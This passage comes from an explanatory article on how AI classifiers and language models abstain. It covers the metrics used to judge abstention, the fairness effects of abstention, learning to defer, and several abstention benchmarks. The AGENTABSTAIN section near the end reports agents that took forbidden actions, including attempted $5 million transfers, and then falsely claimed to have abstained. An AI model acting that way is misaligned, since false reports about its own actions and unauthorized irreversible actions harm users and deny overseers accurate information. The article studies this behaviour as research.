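Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on CIFAR-10, using about 5,000 images to choose thresholds and about 5,000 others to test them. To guarantee an error rate below 1% with 99.9% confidence, the system had to abstain on about 21% of the test images, and 0.92% of its answers were wrong. For a 5% limit at the same confidence, it abstained on only 4%, and 4.86% of its answers were wrong.

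The guarantee does not ensure that the system is useful. If the score ranks answers badly, there may be no threshold that passes, in which case SHIFT-JEV abstains on everything. A stricter threshold can also raise the risk. For example, removing two right answers from a set of nine right and one wrong lowers the selective accuracy from 90% to 87.5%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends another family of guarantees to such cases. Those guarantees limit the error rate on average over repeated samples of validation data, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee limits the risk of the chosen threshold with high probability.

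### When the data change

Both kinds of guarantee depend on future cases coming from the same population as the validation cases. Suppose that, among the scans a classifier answers, it gets 0.5% wrong on those from new machines and 8% wrong on those from old machines. If 95% of the answered scans come from new machines, its selective risk is about 0.9%. If more clinics with old machines join and the share from old machines rises from 5% to 30%, the risk rises to about 2.8%, even though the classifier is as good as before on each type of machine.

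An engineer who knows how the mix has changed can give the old machines' scans more weight in the calculation. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which tests thresholds for detecting objects with laser scanners, notes that such reweighting restores the guarantee if nothing but the mix of inputs has changed. The engineer can also set a separate threshold for each type of machine, but each type needs its own validation cases. With 20 answered scans from old machines and no errors, the engineer could claim only that the risk is below about 14%.

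Neither remedy helps with an unforeseen change. SHIFT-JEV monitors its inputs for signs of change and switches to a stricter threshold when it finds them, but the paper states that no guarantee is possible for unseen changes. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on artificially corrupted images and on cancer-detection data from a hospital system whose data was not used in training. The more the data changed, the further selective accuracy fell below the ideal. The classifiers made errors with high confidence, so abstaining no longer removed the hard cases.

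### Subgroups that abstention can harm

Even if the data stay the same, a low average risk can hide a high risk for some groups. Here is an invented example with 1,000 people, in which the classifier abstains whenever it is unsure:

| | Confident answers | Unsure answers | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy after abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group (900) | 700 right, 20 wrong | 120 right, 60 wrong | 91% | 97% |
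| Smaller group (100) | 10 right, 30 wrong | 30 right, 30 wrong | 40% | 25% |
| Everyone | 710 right, 50 wrong | 150 right, 90 wrong | 86% | 93% |

Abstaining raises accuracy overall and lowers it for the smaller group, because the classifier's confident answers about that group are mostly wrong.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. They trained a network to recognize hair colour, which is correlated with gender in these photos. In the group where the network was least accurate, it got fewer than half of its answers right, and its accuracy fell further as the threshold rose.

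They tested four other datasets. On three of them, a higher threshold sometimes helped the worst group and sometimes harmed it. One of these three was a set of chest X-rays used to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. On the fifth dataset, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of the cases improved accuracy for every group but widened the gaps between them. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

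To explain this, Jones and colleagues arrange the answers on a line from the most confident errors on the left to the most confident correct answers on the right. Abstention removes the low-confidence answers in the middle. They prove that if a group's answers form a symmetric bell curve, a higher threshold raises the group's accuracy when more than half of its answers are correct and lowers it when fewer than half are. Their proof doesn't cover lopsided curves like those for the X-rays.

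As a remedy, they also tested training the network to minimize its loss on whichever group it did worst on. This made accuracy more similar across groups, and raising the threshold then improved accuracy for the worst group on all five datasets. The method requires knowing each person's group during training, which developers often don't.

Later work has looked more at who receives an answer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so a single threshold can withhold more predictions from them. This problem is separate from the one in CelebA, where the network was too confident about the worst group.

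*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) measured abstention in models that predict whether students will answer questions correctly. The models abstained on 20% of cases overall and on 19–22% for each gender. The rate was higher for older students, at 22–29% in school years 9 to 11 compared with 15–18% in years 5 to 8. The paper does not describe this difference as unfair, because it attributes it to how hard the cases were, but notes that equal rates would require a separate threshold for each group. Equal abstention rates wouldn't rule out the problem that Jones and colleagues found, since a system can abstain equally often for two groups and still be much less accurate for one of them.

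Abstention can also make a classifier fairer. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier that has to decide every case cannot always meet certain fairness criteria. It also cites a 2024 method by Yin and colleagues that learns when to abstain while balancing the effect across groups. The paper objects that most such methods check only broad groups, such as men and women, and overlook smaller ones within them. It proposes deciding cases from very small subgroups with evidence from the larger subgroups that contain them, instead of abstaining. Everyone then gets an answer, but it may be wrong if the small subgroup differs from the larger one.

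### Deferring to a person who knows better

When someone else takes over the withheld cases, the best cases to withhold are those on which that person has the larger advantage over the model. They may not be the ones on which the model is least sure. Suppose a classifier and a doctor have these chances of being right on two kinds of scan:

| | Classifier | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 60% | 55% |
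| Scan B | 85% | 98% |

A confidence threshold of 70% sends the A scans to the doctor and leaves the B scans to the classifier. Over 100 scans of each kind, this gives 55 + 85 = 140 right answers. The classifier alone would get 145 right, so deferring this way makes the results worse. Leaving the A scans to the classifier and sending the B scans to the doctor gives 60 + 98 = 158.

Madras and colleagues called training a system to make this choice "learning to defer". If all errors are equally bad and consulting the doctor carries no penalty, the system should defer whenever the doctor is more likely to be right. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a penalty for each consultation and sends the case to whoever has the lowest expected total loss. If the penalty for consulting the doctor is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the expected loss on scan B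 is 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 with the doctor and 0.15 with the classifier, so the classifier should keep both kinds of scan.

Such a system is hard to train because standard methods need a loss that changes smoothly, while the number of errors can jump when a small shift in a score moves a case from the classifier to the doctor. Mozannar and Sontag solve this by treating "defer" as an extra category. For each training case, their loss rewards a high score for the right category, and also for "defer" if the doctor got that case right. They prove that minimizing this loss leads to the best deferral rule, given enough data and a model flexible enough to represent it.

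Real models are limited, which can affect how well this loss works. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes other researchers' finding that, with a limited type of model, training on this loss can miss a perfect combination of classifier and deferral rule even when one exists. It then identifies losses that avoid this problem and keep the original guarantee. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers systems that choose between several experts, each of which can be a person or another model. In one version, developers train the classifier first and add the deferral rule afterwards.

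This depends on records of how the doctor decided the same cases, so the system may defer the wrong cases if a different doctor takes over or the usual one becomes less careful after a day of difficult scans.

### How people react to a system that abstains

Abstaining could also change how people treat the answers they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested this in an online experiment on personal finance, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026). They recruited 600 people and analysed results from the 455 who passed checks that they were paying attention and understood the instructions.

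Each participant made eight decisions, such as choosing a credit card or an investment. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants first chose an option, then saw the AI's advice and could change their choice. Nobody learned whether they or the AI had been right.

The researchers told one group that the AI would advise on every decision, and the other that it would advise only when it judged that its advice would help. In fact, the second group saw "No advice available" on two questions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. Both groups received advice on the last two questions, where the researchers measured how often participants switched to the recommended option.

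The effect depended on how much participants thought they knew about finance. Among the 115 who rated their own knowledge highest, participants accepted 38.2% of recommendations when the AI always advised and 53.3% when it sometimes abstained. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the fall among the less confident participants could be due to chance. The two changes roughly cancel when averaged across the whole sample.

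Abstention seems to have kept the confident participants from losing interest in the advice. When their first choice was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early in the experiment and 41% later. With an AI that sometimes abstained, the figures were 61% and 67%. An exploratory analysis also suggests that abstention had a more positive effect on the accuracy of final choices for confident participants than for the others.

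Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgement. On a five-point scale of mental effort, confident participants reported 2.6 when the AI always advised and 2.1 when it sometimes abstained, while other participants reported 2.8 in both cases. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, so most of the 15-point increase needs another explanation.

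One possible explanation is that needless disagreement irritated some participants. On the two questions where one group got no advice, the AI recommended a different good option to the other group, even to people who had already chosen well. The researchers found no link between how often the AI disagreed with confident participants and how often those participants later accepted its advice, but that group had so few confident participants that their analysis could easily have missed one.

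The AI's recommendations were always good and its abstentions were random, so the experiment did not test the main reason for abstaining, which is to withhold bad advice. It lasted about 15 minutes, and participants rated their own expertise. Doctors who work with such a system for months might respond differently, especially if nobody tells them why it sometimes abstains.

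## How the quality of abstention is measured

Coverage and selective accuracy both depend on the threshold, so one system can look better than another only because its operator set a stricter threshold. Researchers therefore plot selective risk against coverage across all thresholds to get the risk-coverage curve.

### From five answers to a curve

Suppose a system answers five questions. Its answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The strictest threshold lets through only the most confident answer, and each looser threshold adds one more. The last column shows what the selective risk would be if the five answers were in the ideal order, with all the right ones first.

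| Answers given | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Selective risk | Selective risk in the ideal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The five selective risks average about 0.197. This average is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, it estimates the expected selective risk when someone picks the target coverage at random.

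Even the ideal order has an AURC of 0.13, because two of the five answers are wrong and must be included as coverage rises to 100%. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed subtracting this minimum to get the excess AURC, which is about 0.067 here. Their example is a network that misclassifies about 29% of CIFAR-100 photos at full coverage and about 6% of the half it is most confident about. With a perfect ranking, the same network would make no errors until coverage passed 71%.

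The subtraction was meant to separate the quality of the ranking from the classifier's accuracy, but it does so imperfectly. Consider two classifiers whose confidence scores are random numbers, one with an error rate of 40% and one with 10%. The scores are equally useless, but on a large test the excess AURC is about 0.31 for the first classifier and 0.09 for the second. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, divide the excess by the excess a random score would give. Their normalized AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one, whatever the error rate. For the five answers it is 0.067/(0.4 − 0.13), or about 0.25.

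### Why one confident error can dominate

AURC also counts errors among the most confident answers too heavily. The most confident answer is included at every coverage level, and at the lowest level it is the only answer. If it is wrong, the curve starts at a selective risk of 100%.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of all questions, not just the answered ones. For the five answers, this "generalized risk" is 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5. Its average across the five thresholds, the AUGRC, is 0.16, meaning that an average of 16% of all questions receive a wrong answer.

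The table shows how much a single wrong answer adds to each measure when there are five answers in total.

| Position of the wrong answer | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.457 | 0.20 |
| 2nd | 0.257 | 0.16 |
| 3rd | 0.157 | 0.12 |
| 4th | 0.090 | 0.08 |
| 5th | 0.040 | 0.04 |

Moving an error up one place always adds 0.04 to the AUGRC, but it adds 0.05 to the AURC at the bottom of the list and 0.20 at the top.

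Traub and colleagues also derive a formula that splits the AUGRC into two parts:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

Here acc is forced-choice accuracy, and AUROC is the chance that a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one. A perfect ranking removes the first term, and only higher accuracy can reduce the second. The five answers have an accuracy of 0.6 and an AUROC of 5/6, so the formula gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 instead of 0.16. The gap arises because the sample is so small. It equals the error rate divided by twice the number of answers, which is 0.04 for five answers and would be 0.00002 for 10,000 at the same error rate.

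According to the formula, the AUGRC always improves when accuracy rises and the ranking stays the same, or the reverse. The AURC can get worse. Here are two invented systems with ten answers each:

| | Positions of the wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1st and 10th | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| System B | 4th, 5th and 6th | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

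System B is less accurate and ranks its answers worse, but it has the better AURC because its three most confident answers are right.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal in real results on CIFAR-10. One method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another, but a worse AURC, because a handful of its 446 errors were confident ones. The photos behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the AURC was partly measuring mistakes in the dataset. They also compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which scores were in the top three on five of them.

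Whether the heavy weight on confident errors is a flaw depends on how someone will use the system. An operator who wants only the three most confident answers out of ten should prefer system B, which gets all three right, to system A, which gets one wrong. With five or more answers, system A has the lower selective risk. AURC gives every coverage level equal weight, including very low ones that few people would use. Traub and colleagues suggest measuring the area over only part of the coverage range when an application rules out the rest.

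### Measures at one point on the curve

Someone deploying a system has to choose one threshold and needs to know how the system performs at that threshold. One option is to fix the coverage and report the selective risk. At 60% coverage, the five-answer system has a selective risk of 33%. This measure doesn't show how many right answers the system withheld or how well it would perform at another coverage.

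*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports selective accuracy, the share of answered problems that a model gets right. Its method stops a language model partway through a maths problem if a small added network predicts that the final answer will be wrong. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard maths problems, Phi-3 gets 16% right when it has to answer everything. When it abstains on 90% of the problems, its selective accuracy is 64% with this method and 34% with the baselines.

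That is a large improvement, but the model withholds most of its right answers. Out of 1,000 problems, it would answer 100 and get 64 right. If it answered everything, it would get about 160 right, so it withholds about 96 right answers. A score that ranked answers perfectly would make all 100 right, since there are about 160 right answers to choose from. Qwen2.5, a stronger model, reached 91% accuracy at the same abstention rate, against 75% for the best baseline.

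The other option is to set the highest acceptable risk and report how many questions the system can answer within it. This suits an operator with a firm limit on errors, but a small change in the limit can greatly change the result. Raising the limit from 24% to 25% lets the five-answer system answer 80% of questions instead of 40%. A system that just misses the limit may therefore look far worse than one that just meets it.

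AUROC needs no threshold, but it doesn't measure how many answers are right. A system with two right answers and 98 wrong ones has a perfect AUROC if it ranks both right answers first. If it has to answer half the questions, 48 of its 50 answers will be wrong.

### Judging the abstentions themselves

Researchers can also score abstentions by the errors they prevent. Abstention precision is the share of abstentions on which the system would have been wrong. Abstention recall is the share of would-be errors on which the system abstained. In the earlier 100-question example, the system's 40 abstentions prevent 24 of the 30 errors it would have made by answering every question. Its abstention precision is 24/40, or 60%, and its abstention recall is 24/30, or 80%.

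The 16 right answers the system withheld are lost value. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, reports lost value as a share of abstentions, which is 40% here and always equals one minus the precision. This share measures how often a person who takes over a withheld question repeats work the system could have done. Lost value can also be reported as a share of all the right answers the system could have given, which is 16/70, or 23%, and measures how much of the system's ability goes unused.

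High precision may only reflect a system that is often wrong. If a model gets 90% of questions wrong, abstaining at random has a precision of 90%. Precision is therefore best compared with the error rate when the system answers everything, which is the precision random abstention would have. In the 100-question example, that error rate is 30%, so a precision of 60% is twice as good as chance. A system can easily raise its recall by abstaining more, and one that never answers has a recall of 100%.

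All three measures also require knowing what the system would have answered. That is easy when a threshold withholds a finished answer. A language model that replies "I don't know" has produced no answer to check, so researchers must get one from another prompt or from an earlier version of the model. The result depends partly on which source they use.

### Putting everything into one score

A penalized score combines right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, as in the exam score, which subtracts λ for each error. Davidov and colleagues instead give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward r for abstaining. The two scales rank systems identically when r = λ/(1 + λ), so a reward of 0.5 is equivalent to a penalty of 1.

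Scores for systems that can abstain differ in how they count an abstention. Plain accuracy counts it the same as a wrong answer, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. The error rate, meaning the share of all questions answered wrongly, counts it the same as a right answer. Accuracy minus the error rate puts it halfway between the two. A system can therefore change its score by abstaining more or less often, even if it gets no better at choosing when to abstain.

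Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a widely visible score of this kind. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test in which models answer factual questions without web access. The prompt tells them to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A separate language model grades each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The headline score is

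Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

This is the exam score with a penalty of 1, scaled to run from −100 to 100, with partly correct answers earning nothing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the test, calls it the "Net Score". It also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The denominator is every question the model did not get right. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Other researchers use the same name for different quantities. Şenol's "hallucination rate" is the share of all questions answered wrongly. The 100-question system, which gives 54 right answers and 6 wrong ones, has three different error rates:

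| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 6/100 | 6% |
| Selective risk | 6/60 | 10% |
| Hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it | 6/46 | 13% |

Artificial Analysis's version of the hallucination rate can give a model a worse score for answering more questions correctly. Suppose another system gives 80 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and abstains on 14 questions. It makes the same number of errors, and only 7% of its answers are wrong. But its hallucination rate is 6/20, or 30%, because the errors are divided by the number of questions it didn't answer correctly, which is smaller for this system.

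The Omniscience Index has a different weakness, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that never answers scores 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested, because only three scored above 0. They consider this a minor problem in practice, since no model attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

Artificial Analysis no longer uses the combined score in its overall ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the overall index and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. A model that never answered would get the full 5%, or a third of the marks available for the test. Reporting the two numbers separately makes such a model easy to spot, but anyone who adds them up still has to decide how much an abstention is worth.

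### How two systems swap places

Zhang and colleagues give an example of a cautious system that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and a broader one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The table shows how both score on several measures.

| Measure | Cautious system | Broad system | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% | Broad |
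| Selective accuracy | 99% | 90% | Cautious |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% | Cautious |
| Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) | 0.05% | 28.6% | Cautious |
| Score per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | 4.9 | 64 | Broad |
| Score per 100 questions, penalty of 9 | 4.5 | 0 | Cautious |

The broad system scores higher until the penalty reaches about 8.4 points per error. An operator who knows the true penalty can use these scores to choose between the systems as they are. But the scores don't show which system is better at deciding when to abstain, because the broad system might also get 99% right if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

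The ranking of real models also depends on the metric. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% of questions right, with a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right, with a hallucination rate of 26%. Those figures work out to an Omniscience Index of about −10 for GPT-5 and −6 for Haiku. On the current version of the test, a different model leads on each of net score, accuracy and hallucination rate.

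### Comparing systems at the same coverage

A system that produces an answer and a confidence score for every question has a full risk-coverage curve, because its operator can change the score below which answers are withheld. A language model trained to abstain usually has only one point on such a curve, because it decides while generating its reply whether to answer or say it doesn't know. An operator could add a confidence score and withhold more of the model's answers, but could not recover answers to the questions it had already declined.

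Changing the training doesn't give much control either. TruthRL, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, trains a model with a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a chosen value for abstaining. They tried +0.5, 0 and −0.5 for abstaining, on three models and three sets of factual questions. In eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. In the ninth, it moved in the wrong direction, with Llama-3.1-8B answering 46% of PopQA questions when training rewarded abstention and 38% when training penalized it.

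To compare such a model with a thresholded one, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that both answer the same share of questions, then compare selective risk at this matched coverage. The same problem of unequal coverage arises when a group answers more questions after a discussion than before it.

At matched coverage, the system with fewer errors must either give better answers or be better at withholding wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues separate these two effects:

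selective risk = r₀/c − g/c − ((1 − c)/c) × abstention precision

Here r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything, and c is coverage. The net gain g is the share of all questions whose answers training changed from wrong to right, minus the share whose answers it changed from right to wrong. Abstention precision depends on whether the starting model would have been wrong.

When a system abstains using only a threshold, g is zero. The 100-question system has r₀ = 0.3, c = 0.6 and an abstention precision of 0.6, so its selective risk is 0.5 − 0 − 0.4 = 0.1, or 10%. Suppose a trained version also answers 60 questions. Training has corrected a net three answers, and 23 of its 40 abstentions avoid an error, one fewer than before. It gives 30 − 3 − 23 = 4 wrong answers, so its selective risk is 6.7%. The trained version has a lower risk even though it is slightly worse at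 choosing when to abstain.

The experiments showed a similar pattern. TruthRL had an average risk of about 27%, compared with 31% for the untrained model with a threshold on semantic entropy, a score based on how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. Abstention precision was almost identical, at 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for the threshold, so TruthRL's advantage came from better answers. A threshold on a weaker confidence score, the average probability the model gave to the words in its answer, had an abstention precision of only 59.5%. Compared with that threshold, TruthRL would have seemed much better at abstaining.

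Two other abstention-training methods did worse than the threshold. R-Tuning, which trains models on examples that include "I don't know", had an average risk of 29.0%, compared with 23.6% for the threshold at the same coverage. UCPO, a newer method that adjusts rewards during training, had an average risk of 32.0%, compared with 24.6% for the threshold at UCPO's coverage.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to answer correctly and afterwards applied a threshold to the output of a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. Risk was lower than with TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 percentage points. But it was about 5 points lower on the reasoning model Qwen3-8B and slightly higher on the other two models. All three models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

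The accuracy training also shows why AUROC alone can mislead. The training often made the models' confidence scores worse at ranking answers, especially for Llama. AURC still improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence score, often because the gain in accuracy outweighed the worse ranking.

The result of a matched-coverage comparison applies only at the trained model's coverage. Even if the thresholded system were better there, it might be worse at other coverages. The confidence score must also be fine-grained enough to reach the required coverage. In the earlier MedQA experiment, all eight sampled answers agreed on 59% of questions, so no threshold on agreement could produce 40% coverage.

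### Reading the numbers in a real study

Şenol tested a prompting method called chain-of-self-questioning. The model lists the facts it would need to answer a question, rates its confidence in each one, and answers only if the average reaches a threshold. The main test used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 11 models. Şenol compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons before answering but cannot abstain. These are the averages at a threshold of 0.9:

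| | Chain of thought | Self-questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 87.6% |
| Selective accuracy | 86.9% | 89.7% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 13.1% | 8.9% |
| Right answers, share of all questions | 86.9% | 78.7% |

Şenol emphasizes that the share of wrong answers fell by about a third, and fell for all 11 models. The last row, which follows from the others, shows that right answers fell too. Out of 817 questions, the average model gave about 34 fewer wrong answers and 67 fewer right ones. Self-questioning therefore improves the total score only if a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

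The lost value figures are consistent with this. The average model abstained on 100.5 questions, and chain of thought had answered 68.7% of them correctly, so abstention precision was 31.3%. Random abstention would achieve 13.1%, so the models' stated confidence carries information. But the models abstained on only about three in ten of the questions that chain of thought got wrong. With a perfect ranking, the same number of abstentions could have removed nearly all of those errors and raised selective accuracy to about 99%.

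The confidence threshold gave operators little control over coverage between 0.5 and 0.8. Raising it across that range reduced coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, because the models' stated confidence clustered at high values. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced coverage by another six points.

One variant of the method averages confidence only over the facts that the model labels as critical. At the same threshold, it answered slightly more questions (88.6%) and had a lower lost value (64.0% of abstentions), but it gave wrong answers to 9.2% of all questions, compared with 8.9% for the main version. The choice between them again depends on which difference matters more.

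Abstention worked much better in a smaller test of five of the models on 300 open-ended questions from Natural Questions. Coverage was 83%, and selective accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.0%. Wrong answers fell from 41.2% to 27.4% of all questions, while right answers fell only from 58.8% to 55.6%. For every right answer lost, the models avoided about four errors. Models using chain of thought made far more errors on these questions, so an abstention was more likely to prevent one.

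The TruthfulQA results warrant caution. When the models answered directly, eight of the 11 scored between 89.0% and 89.2%, including the small Mistral 7B and the much more capable GPT-5.5. Models that differ so much would not normally tie. Something about the questions or their official answers may be limiting the scores, as wrong labels did for some of the photos in CIFAR-10. If so, no measure of a model's confidence could be expected to catch some of the remaining errors.

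The comparison also doesn't show whether self-questioning is a good way to choose when to abstain. Chain of thought had to answer every question, so abstaining based on almost any informative confidence score could have improved on its selective accuracy. A stricter test would sample several chain-of-thought answers to each question, withhold answers to the 12% of questions with the least agreement, and compare the two methods at the same coverage.

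## Whether language models abstain when they should

Language models almost always recognize some kinds of unanswerable question and almost always miss others. Any definite answer to an unanswerable question is wrong, so a model can do well on ordinary tests and still fail badly on questions of this type.

### Questions that have no answer

To measure this, Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench, a benchmark of more than 35,000 questions. They reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17 in which abstaining is sometimes the right response, and made three more from mathematics and science tests. The benchmark covers the six kinds of unanswerable question from the first section, such as those with a false premise or a missing detail. To make the new datasets, they deleted everything before the final question in each problem. For example, "A baker makes 24 rolls and sells 9. How many are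 left?" would become "How many are left?" They also kept the original problems, which a model should answer.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, classified each reply as an abstention or not. It matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between the tested models mean little. The main measure was abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Precision was generally high, meaning that when models abstained, the question usually called for it.

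Recall was nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer, and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. The models had trouble with every kind of question except those with unknown answers. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages, but no model was best on every set. For example, OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises.

Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference in average abstention recall between versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Models that answered more accurately tended to abstain better on mathematics problems with missing details, but worse on questions whose answers had changed since training, perhaps because these models had learned more facts that were now out of date.

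### What training for reasoning does

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models were on average 24% worse at abstaining, and they were worse even in mathematics and science, where s1.1 had become more accurate on answerable questions.

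When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, raising its limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall did not improve on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Similar tests on o1 gave mixed results.

The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models, released a copy after each stage of training, which helps locate the problem. Training on example replies and then on human preferences improved recall for most kinds of question. But recall on questions with missing details dropped sharply during the first of these stages, possibly because the examples included few such questions. A later stage, which rewarded the model for verifiably correct results, lowered recall again. This fits the argument that right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing, although one family of models and two pairs are weak evidence for a general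 rule.

The reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. Telling the models in advance in which situations to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. So the models fail partly because of how they handle signs of doubt. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that instructions alone can fix the problem. Their results are for an earlier generation of models, from 2024 and early 2025.

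### Knowing when not to act

An agent that uses software to carry out tasks can do harm that a wrong answer cannot. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. If the agent cancels first and then finds no suitable seat, an apology doesn't restore the booking. (Each agent in their tests worked alone.)

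Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other is the same except for one change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail or a tool that fails. In one of these altered tasks, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy, but a registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one, so the agent should stop and report the conflict.

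An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts scores zero, and so does one that never acts. An agent that acts at random with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, Liu and colleagues checked the agent's log for the forbidden action and had GPT-5.4 judge its final message. An agent passed the abstention task only if it did not take the action and also refused or asked for clarification. For tasks that only require a report, they relied on GPT-5.4's judgment alone.

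They tested 17 models:

- OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B
- Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro
- MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

| | Right when it should act | Right when it should abstain | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
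| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

No model passed 60% of pairs. The top two were statistically tied but had opposite weaknesses, and Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting. Skill at one task of a pair barely predicted skill at the other. If the two skills were unrelated, Gemini 3.1 Pro would pass about 0.905 × 0.654 = 59% of pairs, which matches its actual result.

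Agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool, passing 67% of those pairs on average, and worst when pieces of evidence conflicted, passing 28%. When the instructions contradicted themselves, agents abstained correctly only 41% of the time, although they completed 90% of the matching tasks. In tasks where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen that reason in a tool's output.

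Agents also took no more care when their actions had consequences. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of tasks that would change something, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only required a report.

Across all tasks that called for abstention, agents stopped and explained themselves in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8%, they held back without saying so clearly, which does no damage but leaves the user uninformed. In 19.7%, they went ahead as if nothing were wrong. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, they acted and then claimed to have abstained. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

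Newer models were not always better at abstaining. Successive Claude models improved by 13 percentage points and Gemini models by 22, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting but worse at abstaining. The tests don't include the leading models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and each model tried each task only once. Software generated the tasks, but three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each of them rated at least 94% of the pairs well designed.

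### Does an abstention express real uncertainty?

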